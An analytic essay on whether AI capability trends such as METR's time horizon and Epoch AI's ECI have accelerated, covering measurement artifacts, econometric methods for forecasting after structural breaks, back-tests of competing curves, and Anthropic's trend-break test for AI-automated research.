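Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because they require many steps to go right. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore gain slowly on short tasks and faster on long ones. The critic found that the share of METR's tasks that models solve started to rise faster once it passed about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks end. Each rise of about 6 percentage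 points in that share corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, so the horizon also started doubling faster at that point.

This would also explain the odd result for Opus 4.6. A single curve's slope has to fall between the slope that fits short tasks, where success changes slowly with length, and the slope that fits long ones, where it changes quickly. Making every short task a success removes the slow change, so the curve gets steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

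The timing fits less well. GPT-3.5, with a horizon of about 30 seconds, was at the seam in 2022, and GPT-4 was well past it in March 2023, a year before the estimated break. The seam could explain slow growth up to GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the lull afterward as easily. This mismatch doesn't rule the argument out, because one curve covers both sets of tasks, so the short tasks still affect the horizons of models that have mostly mastered them. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, which should still show most of the bend, can't rule it out either, because they use the same tasks. One reader of the critique replied that people have learned to measure and predict complicated things before, which is true but doesn't address the seam.

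The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration if the same artifact might affect both, even if this is unproven. Suppose a measure is three times as likely to bend in 2024 if progress sped up as if it did not. If the two measures are independent, bends in both multiply the odds of a real acceleration by nine. If the same artifact would bend both, the second measure adds almost nothing, and the odds are multiplied by little more than three.

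### Which models reach the chart

A frontier series can also change pace because more models have a chance of setting the record. Record scores tend to include some luck, and the expected amount increases with the number of such models. If errors are independent and normal, the best score from two equally capable models is 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, and the best from ten is 1.54 too high. GPT-4's ECI interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so going from two models to ten would raise the frontier by about 2.6 points without any gain in capability. That is nearly four months of progress at the pace before 2024. The effect is mainly a one-off jump, but it looks like faster growth if the number of models rises over several years.

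More frequent releases also add a temporary rise to any series that records the best available model at regular intervals, such as the daily interpolation covered in a later section. If capability grows by 8.3 points a year and a new frontier model comes out once a year, the best public model is on average half a year old and 4.1 points behind current capability. With monthly releases, the lag is about 0.3 points. The series therefore rises by an extra 3.8 points while developers move from yearly to monthly releases. Fitting a line to scores at their release dates avoids this, although the later period still gets more weight because it has more releases.

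Evaluators also choose which releases to test. METR says its results page should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. The May 2026 version of the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. A gap on the chart may therefore reflect a model METR had not measured rather than a pause in progress.

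At the other end of the series, the early points are based on little data but strongly affect the slope. The interval for Gopher, the first model in Epoch AI's extended ECI series, is 28 points wide. If the 17 frontier models were evenly spaced over four years, moving Gopher from the middle of its interval to either end would change the fitted slope by 1.1 points a year, or about a tenth.

### Checking for a measurement break

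The most useful check is to run the old and new instruments on the same models, as METR did, including models from the whole range of ability. If the two sets of scores differ by a constant, the analyst can subtract it and join the series, but no constant will work if the difference grows with ability. Among the seven models above, each doubling on METR's old suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. The two doubling times, 165 and 131, have the same ratio, so a change of scale is enough to explain the faster trend from 2023.

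Several other checks need only existing data.

- Refit the whole series on tasks that never changed. METR's two suites have 102 of these. The drawback is that a fixed set eventually becomes too easy.
- Refit with another curve, or with the same steepness for every AI model. In METR's tests, a common steepness predicted results on unseen groups of tasks best. A break that disappears under an equally good fit is weak evidence of faster progress.
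- Repeat the fit without the tasks or benchmarks that have the most influence on the newest models.
- Use all models from a fixed group of developers instead of only the record holders, to limit the effect of a growing field.
- Compare developers who reached the same score at different times. A seam in the instrument should bend each developer's series at the same score, whatever the date. This is only suggestive when slower developers also adopted new training methods later.

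An analyst can also look for a bend in a series whose definition never changed. On METR's original suite, the time horizon's doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 165 from 2023 and 109 from 2024, so the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 did not create the speed-up, although a shift from one set of tasks to another within the original suite still could have. WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration when Epoch AI compared it with ECI. The critic takes this as evidence of a common artifact, since WeirdML does not combine old and new tests. It could equally mean that progress sped up in some skills but not in those WeirdML measures.

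## Extrapolating after a break: what the old fit is still good for

After a trend breaks, a forecaster has to choose a starting point and a slope for the next forecast, whether the break came from a change in AI progress or in how it was measured. The fit made before the break supplies both, but either may now be wrong. The size of the error depends on how the forecasting model treats deviations from the trend.

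### What each model forecasts

A trend-stationary model forecasts a return to its trend line. If the latest score is u above the line, the forecast for h years ahead is the line's value at that date plus ρ^h × u, where ρ is the share of a deviation that remains after each year. A random walk with drift adds h years of average growth to the latest score. A local linear trend is an unobserved-components model whose slope follows a random walk. Its forecast extends the latest estimated slope from the latest estimated level.

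The next table applies all three models to the invented series with a shock or break around year 3. Each forecast for year 6 uses data up to year 4. The first two models keep the old growth rate of 2 points a year, and ρ is one half. The local linear trend takes the latest score as its level and moves its slope halfway towards each new yearly change.

| Invented series | Actual score in year 6 | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift | Local linear trend |
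|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock of 4 in year 3, halving each year | 22.5 | 22.5 | 24 | 24 |
| Level shift of 4 in year 3 | 26 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| Slope change from 2 to 4 after year 3 | 28 | 22.5 | 24 | 26 |

The fixed trend's forecast is exactly right when the shock fades, and the random walk's is exactly right when the level shifts. The local linear trend comes closest after the slope change, but it overshoots after the level shift because its slope estimate still includes part of the jump.

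After a slope change of g, the errors also develop differently over time. If the break happened s years ago, the fixed trend falls short by g(s + h) − ρ^h × gs, which grows each year the forecaster keeps the old line. The random walk falls short by gh however long ago the break was, because it starts from the latest score. The local linear trend also starts gh short, but its error shrinks as its estimated slope approaches the new one.

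### Four forecasts of ECI

In Epoch AI's two-line fit to ECI, the slope rises by g = 7.2 points a year, from 8.3 to 15.5, and about 42% of the four-year sample comes after the break. If the faster slope holds for one more year after December 2025 and there is no noise, four simple forecasts for December 2026 give the following results.

| Forecast | Growth from the December 2025 level | Shortfall |
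|---|---|---|
| Pre-break line, extended | −3.8 | 19.3 |
| One line through all the data | +7.0 | 8.5 |
| All-data slope, started from the last point | +11.0 | 4.5 |
| Post-break line, extended | +15.5 | 0 |

The pre-break line leaves out 1.68 years of faster growth before the forecast starts and another year after, so it falls short by 7.2 × 2.68. It would not reach the December 2025 level until mid-2027.

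The shortfall of the all-data line has two parts. The first is the gap that already exists at the end of the sample. With T as the sample length and m as the share of it after the break, the extra growth since the break has added gmT to the final score. A least-squares line passes through the average date and average score. The break raises the average score by gm²T/2 and the fitted slope by gm²(3 − 2m), so at the end of the sample it raises the line by

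gm²T/2 + gm²(3 − 2m) × T/2 = gm²T(2 − m)

Subtracting this from gmT leaves a gap of g(1 − m)²mT, or 4.1 points. The second part is the error in the slope, which is g[1 − m²(3 − 2m)], or g(1 − m)²(1 + 2m), for each year of the forecast. Together they give

shortfall = g(1 − m)²[mT + h(1 + 2m)]

With m = 0.42, T = 4 and h = 1, this is 7.2 × 0.336 × 3.52 = 8.5 points.

Starting from the last point removes only the first part of the error. That part is nearly half of the error at one year but less than a quarter at three years, when the all-data line falls 17.4 points short.

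Refitting the line as new models come out helps only slowly. If the new pace continued until three years after the break, the one-year shortfall would still be 7.0 points. The gap at the end of the sample would hardly have changed, because it peaks when the periods before and after the break are equally long.

The ranking depends on the faster slope continuing. If growth had returned to 8.3 points a year in December 2025, the post-break line would overshoot by 7.2 points, and a line extended from the last point at the all-data slope would overshoot by 2.7. The single line fitted to all the data would miss by only 1.3, because the errors from its low starting point and steep slope nearly cancel out.

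### Starting from the latest score

The third forecast's adjustment, adding the model's latest residual to the forecasts, is what economists call an intercept correction. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when this helps. If only the constant changed, and it changed before the forecast began, adding the latest residual at every step removes the bias completely. If the trend coefficient changed, some bias remains. When errors don't carry over from one period to the next, the remaining bias is gh, the same as for a random walk with the old drift.

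The correction also carries the latest score's error into the forecast. In a frontier series, that error includes any luck behind the latest record. If errors are independent, the correction doubles the variance of the forecast error, and Clements and Hendry found that the variance more than doubles when shocks persist.

Clements and Hendry tested the idea on UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated their models on data up to 1979 and forecast from successive dates up to early 1993. One model included a long-run relationship between the three series, which seems to have changed in the 1980s. The table shows this model's errors in forecasting hourly earnings three years ahead, in approximate percentages. The last column gives the root mean square error, which combines the average error and the spread.

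| Method | Average overprediction | Standard deviation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Add the latest residual | 3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Add the average of the last four residuals | 4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Model in differences | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Adding the latest residual removed most of the bias but made the forecasts worse overall. Averaging four residuals did slightly better than no correction, and much better one year ahead, where it cut the combined error from 5.2% to 3.2%.

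For ECI, averaging the last four residuals would probably make forecasts worse. Residuals keep growing after a slope change, so the average lags behind the latest value. With evenly spaced frontier models, it would correct only 2.5 of the 4.1 points. Averaging also reduces noise, but in a one-year forecast this would make up for the lag only if scores had a standard deviation above about 4.7 points, and GPT-4's interval implies 2.7.

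The model in differences, which did best at three years, has no equilibrium to return to, so it adapts to a level shift automatically. After a slope change, it still uses average past growth. For ECI, that average is 11.3 points a year, and the forecast falls 4.2 points short after one year.

### Estimating the new slope early

Removing the rest of the shortfall requires an estimate of the new slope. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) show in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that one or two observations are sometimes enough. After a forecast with a large error, the forecaster gives the observation it missed its own dummy variable, which fits that observation exactly and stops it from tilting the old line. If the next forecast misses by more in the same direction, a change in trend is more likely than an outlier or a level shift. The forecaster then replaces the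 dummies with a new trend that starts at the break, and checks whether the dummies are still needed.

Castle and colleagues applied this to UK consumer prices, where annual inflation rose from mid-2021 to a peak above 9% in late 2022. A forecast using data up to April 2022 tracked about the next 16 months, including the start of the fall in inflation, with a typical error of 0.47%. The forecaster would have chosen the form of the newest trend from two observations and estimated it from one. They made these forecasts after the event, but used only the price data available at each date.

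The method works when the slope change is large compared with the noise. In simulations with 80 observations before the break, when the slope changed by at least four standard deviations of noise per period, the first observation after the break was significant at the 1% level more than 90% of the time. When the slope changed by two standard deviations, it took two observations to detect the break this reliably. When there was no break, adding a new trend made the forecasts worse, especially with one observation.

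The ECI break is well below that range. The change of 7.2 points a year amounts to 1.7 points per frontier release, about 0.6 of the standard deviation implied by GPT-4's interval. A forecaster who projected a new trend from the first surprising model in 2024 would mostly have been projecting noise.

### How much old data to include

Waiting for more data is the obvious alternative, but it leaves the forecaster with a short post-break sample in the meantime. A line fitted only to that sample has no bias from the break, but a large variance. Older data would reduce the variance and bring back some bias. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the best estimation window can therefore start before the break. They find that it should include more old data when

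- the break is small
- few observations have arrived since the break
- the noise is greater after the break than before it.

The following calculation shows the size of the trade-off for a series like ECI. It assumes 17 evenly spaced frontier models over four years, seven of them after the break, with independent noise of 2 points and a known break date. The errors are for the underlying trend one year after the last model, and the final column is again a root mean square.

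| Pre-break models included | Bias | Standard error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| All 10 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

Including one or two pre-break models reduces the error slightly, but including all ten nearly triples it. The benefit is greater soon after the break. With only three post-break models, adding the last two pre-break models cuts the combined error from 7.5 points to 5.1.

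If the level did not jump at the break, a hinge makes better use of the old data. The pre-break line then sets where the new line starts but does not directly affect its slope. In the seven-model example, a hinge at the right date has a standard error of 2.4 points and no bias, which is better than any window in the table.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the break date. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations and compared several ways of choosing the window. One method estimated the break date and discarded all earlier data. Another, called pooling, averaged the forecasts from every permitted starting point without estimating the date. The table gives squared forecast errors relative to a model that used all the data, for a break three quarters of the way through.

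| Break in the effect of a predictor | Post-break data, true date | Post-break data, estimated date | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Large | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Pooling works best when the break is small, because its date is hard to estimate. When the break is large, averaging in so many old windows hurts the forecast more than getting the date wrong. With no break, pooling was 3% worse than using all the data.

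They also tried cross-validation, which picks the starting point that would have given the best forecasts over the last quarter of the sample. It did well in many of the simulations. With 17 frontier models, however, the last quarter is only about four scores, so one lucky record could determine which starting point it picks.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive weights that minimise the expected squared error of the next forecast. For a series that varies around a mean, with one break in that mean, all observations on the same side of the break get the same weight. Each later observation gets

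1 + n₁λ²

times the weight of each earlier one, where n₁ is the number of earlier observations and λ is the size of the break in standard deviations of noise. With ten observations before the break and seven after it, a break of half a standard deviation gives a ratio of 3.5, and the old data keep 29% of the total weight. A break of one standard deviation gives a ratio of 11 and leaves them 11%.

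Weighting old data instead of discarding it helps most when the break is small. With 95 observations before a break of half a standard deviation and five after it, the best weights reduced the squared error by 10% compared with equal weights, while using only post-break data reduced it by 3%. For a break of two standard deviations, both methods reduced it by 74%.

These weights depend on the date and size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues show that in a long sample an error in the date matters much more than an error in the size. If the date is unknown, they average the weights over all possible dates, which makes the weight of observation t out of n roughly proportional to −ln(1 − t/n). In a series of 17, the newest observation would get nearly four times the weight of the middle one. When they forecast real GDP in nine industrial economies, the averaged weights gave the largest improvement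 over equal weighting, while methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly.

Their formulas assume that the predictors behave alike throughout the sample and that the forecast is one period ahead. They don't apply directly to a line fitted to ECI, because its predictor is time, which keeps increasing, and a one-year forecast covers several releases. The formulas are better suited to growth rates, although changes in ECI between models released at uneven intervals are very noisy.

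### What to keep from the old fit

Even when the old line is no longer a good forecast, parts of it may still be useful.

The old fit can serve as a baseline for what would have happened without the break. This assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, which the data after the break can't confirm. For ECI, the pre-break line implies that the break had added about 12 points by December 2025. Epoch AI's interval for the early slope, 6 to 11 points a year, gives a gain of about 8 to 16 points if the later slope and the point where the two lines meet are held fixed. The baseline must also come from the pre-break part of the fit. The gain looks like only 4 points when measured from a single line through all the data, because the post-break data raise that line.

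The old slope can serve as a prior for the new one, a starting estimate that the forecaster adjusts as data arrive. This makes sense if slopes before and after breaks tend to be similar. Suppose the prior for the new slope is centered on the old slope of 8.3 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4. With three post-break models and the same 2 points of noise as before, the new slope has a standard error of 6.0, so the best estimate moves 31% of the way from the old slope to the new one. If a fit to the three models gives 15.5, the estimate is 10.5. If a fit to seven models gives the same slope, the standard error is 1.6 and the estimate rises to 14.5. A prior that is too narrow would keep the forecast near the old slope for too long after a large break, and the standard deviation of 4 is close to a guess when the series has only one earlier slope.

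The spread of the old residuals can help set the width of the new forecast interval. Three points around a fitted line leave one degree of freedom, so a 95% interval must extend 12.7 standard errors on either side. Adding the residuals of ten pre-break models reduces this to 2.3. This works only if the noise has not changed, and in AI series it can change in either direction. ECI's earliest frontier models had unusually large residuals, so using them would make the interval too wide. METR's newest horizons are much less certain than its early ones, so using the old spread would make the interval too narrow. Residuals from a single line fitted across the break are unsuitable. In the ECI data, their standard deviation is about 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 around the hinge.

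The remaining candidate for reuse is the persistence ρ, which determines how much of an unusually good score to carry forward. The old estimate is safe to reuse if shocks still fade as they did before and the old fit did not overlook a break. An overlooked break would make ordinary luck look like lasting progress. With only ten early frontier models, it is better to report forecasts for both a low and a high ρ.

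### Allowing for the next break

All of these methods assume that no further break occurs before the forecast date. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) drops that assumption by treating breaks as a random process. Its method uses past breaks to estimate how long regimes last and how much the parameters vary between them. The forecast averages over the possible futures. If the current regime survives each period with probability p, it lasts through the next h periods with probability p^h, and in that case the current parameters apply. Otherwise the method draws new parameters from a distribution estimated from all earlier regimes.

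The working-paper version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), applied this to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. It found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and forecast the following five years. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the full sample and 2.00 for one that used only the latest five years. In 2001 and 2002, when rates fell sharply, about two thirds of the outcomes were below the 5th percentile or above the 95th of the forecasts that assumed no new break, compared with none for the forecasts that allowed for one.

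Intervals widen for two reasons. A longer forecast gives more time for a break to occur, and an early break has longer to move the series away from its old path. Suppose slope changes arrive at random at a rate of r a year, are as likely to be up as down, and have a typical (root-mean-square) size of G. They add

rG²h³/3

to the variance of the forecast error. If ECI has one such change every four years, each of about 7.2 points a year, this adds a standard deviation of 2.1 points at one year and 10.8 at three. Uncertainty about the current slope contributes only about 1.5 and 4.6, judging by Epoch AI's interval of 13 to 18. In a three-year forecast, the chance of another break is therefore the larger source of error.

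Allowing for future breaks can also shift the central forecast. The method of Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann draws the parameters after each new break from a distribution centred on typical past values. ECI's two slopes average 11.9 points a year. If new slopes were centred on that value, and breaks arrived every four years on average, expected growth over three years would fall from 46.5 points to 43.3.

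The Treasury bill series had seven regimes from which to estimate that distribution. Most of the prior settings had little effect on the results, but a prior that allowed too little variation between regimes made the estimates for all of them cluster around a common average. ECI has two regimes at most, so the data provide very little information about the size of the next change, and the forecaster's assumption largely determines the width of a long-range interval.

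## Which curves predicted later AI capability best

When the data cannot settle a forecaster's assumptions in advance, later data can at least test them. An analyst fits each curve to the scores available on some past date, extends it, and compares it with the scores that followed. Epoch AI did this for eight curves in its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*

### Eight curves, four measures

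Epoch AI used four measures of capability. The first was ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the newer task suite. The third was a mathematics index that combined results on individual questions from several competition and research-level benchmarks. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

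| Curve | Form | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new slope when the new type appears |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one breakpoint if BIC prefers it | Constant, apart from one possible break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
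| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

METR's horizons were already in logarithms, so the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

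Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways, to check that the result did not depend on which models counted:

- only the models that beat every earlier one
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best available score on each day, held flat between records
- the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records.

The last version stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

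Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, measured the errors on later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the other series, the first cut-off fell between January 2024 and January 2025, so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. Epoch AI mainly compared the curves by their root mean square error over the six months after each cut-off. It chose the six-month horizon in advance as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and working with a short record.

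### What won, and by how little

Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

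These three results overlap. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME among the inputs to ECI, and the mathematics index uses the same three benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

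Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split on each measure, so the trial could not fix a growth rate. Six months is too short to separate them. The quadratic fitted to the 17 frontier ECI scores from December 2025, for example, gets steeper by about 2.6 points a year each year. Compared with a straight line that has the same height and slope at the end of the data, it gains only

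½ × 2.6 × 0.5² ≈ 0.3 points

in six months, far less than the measurement error in a single score. After three years the gap would be 12 points. The number of trials also overstates the evidence, because successive windows differ by one observation and all of them concern the same change of pace.

On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted later scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and its first window ended in January 2025, after they had arrived, so none of the trials could test whether a line fitted before their arrival would have failed.

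### Sorting models after the event

The reasoning split relies on information that nobody had in mid-2024. Estimating the slope of its second line requires reasoning models from at least two dates. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, on the same day in September 2024, and o1 followed in December. Epoch AI also chose the two groups after reasoning models had clearly pulled ahead. The split can be used to estimate how fast an existing type of model will improve, but it can't be used to predict whether another type is coming or how big the next jump will be.

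The reasoning-model labels also depend partly on release date, because for simplicity Epoch AI's September update counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model.

The slower line, for non-reasoning models, also averages a slow year and a fast one into its slope of 6 points a year. The record for these models rose by 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Reasoning may explain the jump and much of the later growth, but sorting models by type does not explain why non-reasoning models sped up first.

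### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues ran a single test of whether a trend fitted before reasoning models appeared would hold afterward. They fitted a line to frontier models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line slightly underestimated the models that followed. They describe the cutoff date as "in some sense maximally pessimistic" because they chose it to fall just before the first reasoning models.

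The forecast from the same cut-off misses by more with Epoch AI's December 2025 scores. A line through the nine frontier models released by the cut-off rises 8.3 points a year. It underpredicts o1-mini by 3.6 points, o1 by 7.2 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, by 9.7. The GPT-5 gap equals about 14 months of progress at the old pace. Most of that gap had opened by December 2024, which is why a curve with a jump does well on these data.

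GPT-5's actual score would still have fallen just inside a 90% prediction interval. That interval would have extended about 10 points either way because the earliest scores scatter so widely around the line.

### The case for a plateau

Epoch AI required its five smooth curves to stay straight or bend upwards, so the trial did little to test whether progress is about to level off. Ge and colleagues argue in a February 2026 paper that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth.

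Their model multiplies the S-curves of successive technologies, so the growth rates add up while all the technologies are young. Each time a technology matures, the total growth rate falls, and it approaches zero after the last one matures. On this view, a long exponential trend is a series of well-timed breakthroughs. Extending the trend therefore assumes that more breakthroughs will arrive on schedule, and a good fit to past data is no evidence that they will.

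The fitted version has two components, the underlying language model and reasoning. The table gives typical errors in minutes, converted from mean squared errors, for 15 models with horizons of up to 162 minutes.

| Curve | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 |
| Two components, S-curves | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Two components, flexible splines | 23 |
| Two components, exponentials | 54 |

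Ge and colleagues caution against reading much into the ranking. They measured every error on the data used for the fit, the two-component models have more parameters than METR's line, and the fitting methods minimised different errors. METR's line, for example, minimises errors in the logarithm, while the single S-curve minimises errors in minutes, which gives it an advantage in this table.

The dates are a better test. Growth from reasoning was projected to peak in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. An exponential refitted to the same 15 models gives a horizon of about 3 hours in February 2026 and a little under 5 hours in July.

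The measured horizon exceeded both curves before they were expected to diverge. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with a lower bound of 5 hours. Globaia puts the longest horizon in April at roughly 17 hours, just beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The newer task suite explains little of the excess, since it lengthened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%. An S-curve grows fastest at half its final height, so a horizon of about 5 hours in June 2026 would imply a ceiling of roughly 10 hours, or somewhat more if the underlying models were still improving.

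ECI provides a check that does not depend on METR's longest tasks. In the two-component fit, the percentage growth rate of the reasoning part falls to half its initial value by June 2026. ECI roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so under this fit it should have slowed too. Instead, the ECI frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

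No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September 2026, but that 12-week pause was shorter than the 15 weeks between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The plateau that Ge and colleagues dated to 2026 therefore did not appear on time. This does not refute their broader argument, which sets no date. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that data from before a slowdown could not have ruled it out.

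### The 2025 break against 2026 scores

Epoch AI fitted its hinge in December 2025 to data ending with Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, five later models had set new records. To test the hinge, the table compares their scores with three curves fitted to the same 17 frontier points and extended without adjustment.

| Model | Released | ECI | Hinge | Quadratic | Single line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
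| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.3 | 154.9 | 151.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.9 | 158.8 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 161.1 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 163.4 | 156.9 |
| Root mean square error | | | 0.78 | 0.75 | 4.7 |

The hinge predicted later scores very well. The single line was too low every time, and by June the pre-break line was 15 points too low. Some of the hinge's accuracy must be luck, because its errors are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The interval for Claude Fable 5's score, for example, runs from 159 to 166.

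The comparison is fair only if the scale stayed the same. Epoch AI left its two reference scores, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, unchanged. Across the eight frontier models from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, the scores in the two tables differ by 0.1 points on average and by 1.2 at most, so there is no general shift to remove.

The newest scores are less settled. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September both scores were about 1.5 points higher. Against the June score for Claude Fable 5, the hinge's prediction would have been about 2 points too high and the single line's 4 points too low, so the hinge would still have been closer.

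The newer table also shows a probable dating error in the older one. The December fit gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132 in May 2024, but the September table lists 127 for the May version and 133 for the September 2024 version. If the older score belongs to the later version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro on the frontier. With that change, the refitted hinge still has a break, which moves from 8 April to early May 2024, with slopes of 8.2 points a year before it and 16.2 after.

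Scores from November 2026 onwards need a new comparison, because Epoch AI moved ECI to a Bayesian model on 4 November. The index has also grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. If the scale has not changed, the 2025 hinge predicts a score of about 169.5 for a record set on 12 November. Epoch AI's September trend for reasoning models predicts 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.

### One break, several or a smooth curve

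The 2026 scores are strong evidence against constant growth since 2021, but they do not show whether the growth rate changed suddenly or gradually. The hinge and the quadratic have almost the same error, although the hinge has a constant slope after 2024 and the quadratic keeps getting steeper. Their forecasts differ by only 2 points at the end of 2026 but by 7 points at the end of 2027. Scores from a few frontier models could be enough to detect the larger difference if the scale stays consistent.

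ECI shows no second break so far. Its frontier rose 15.0 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, compared with 14.8 from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro. Jaffe and Sherburn found a break in research skill in December 2025, but no matching break is visible in the general index, which is a reason to forecast the two separately.

METR's series could contain another bend. The time horizon rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to roughly 17 hours by April 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, compared with 131 days for the trend since 2023. The three-month estimate depends on readings at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

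## Using a trend break to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research

A break in a capability trend can also serve as evidence in a safety decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to cross it involves a trend break. AI progress would have to speed up dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean two years of progress in one, for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

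Anthropic used to rule out a dramatic speed-up by showing that its models failed certain research tasks. By April 2026 its newest model passed all but one of them, so the company added a test based on the trend.

### Three breakpoints and one new model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, introduced this test. It adapts Ho and colleagues' slope ratio to the company's own version of ECI, called AECI. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. To calculate the ratio, Anthropic

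1. takes each Claude model's best score across its settings
2. drops every model that did not beat all earlier Claude models
3. picks a breakpoint and fits one line before it and another after it
4. divides the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic did this with breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios, with slopes in AECI points a year.

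| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The highest ratio, which comes from placing the break at Opus 4.6, is based on very little data. Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the second line passes exactly through its score. Because the two models were released only 61 days apart, an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score changes the later slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. With the same scores, the ratio would have been 2.9 if Mythos Preview had been released 30 days later, and 8.5 if it had been released 30 days earlier.

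The score was unusually uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly. In June, Anthropic gave its best version 158.9 points, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The ratio changes by about 2.5 from one end of that interval to the other. The interval is probably too narrow, perhaps half as wide as it should be, because Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index on overlapping samples of 80% of the benchmarks.

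### Three explanations with the same fit

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, measures the surprise more directly. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. (Anthropic refits the whole index for each report, which may explain why this slope differs from those in the table.)

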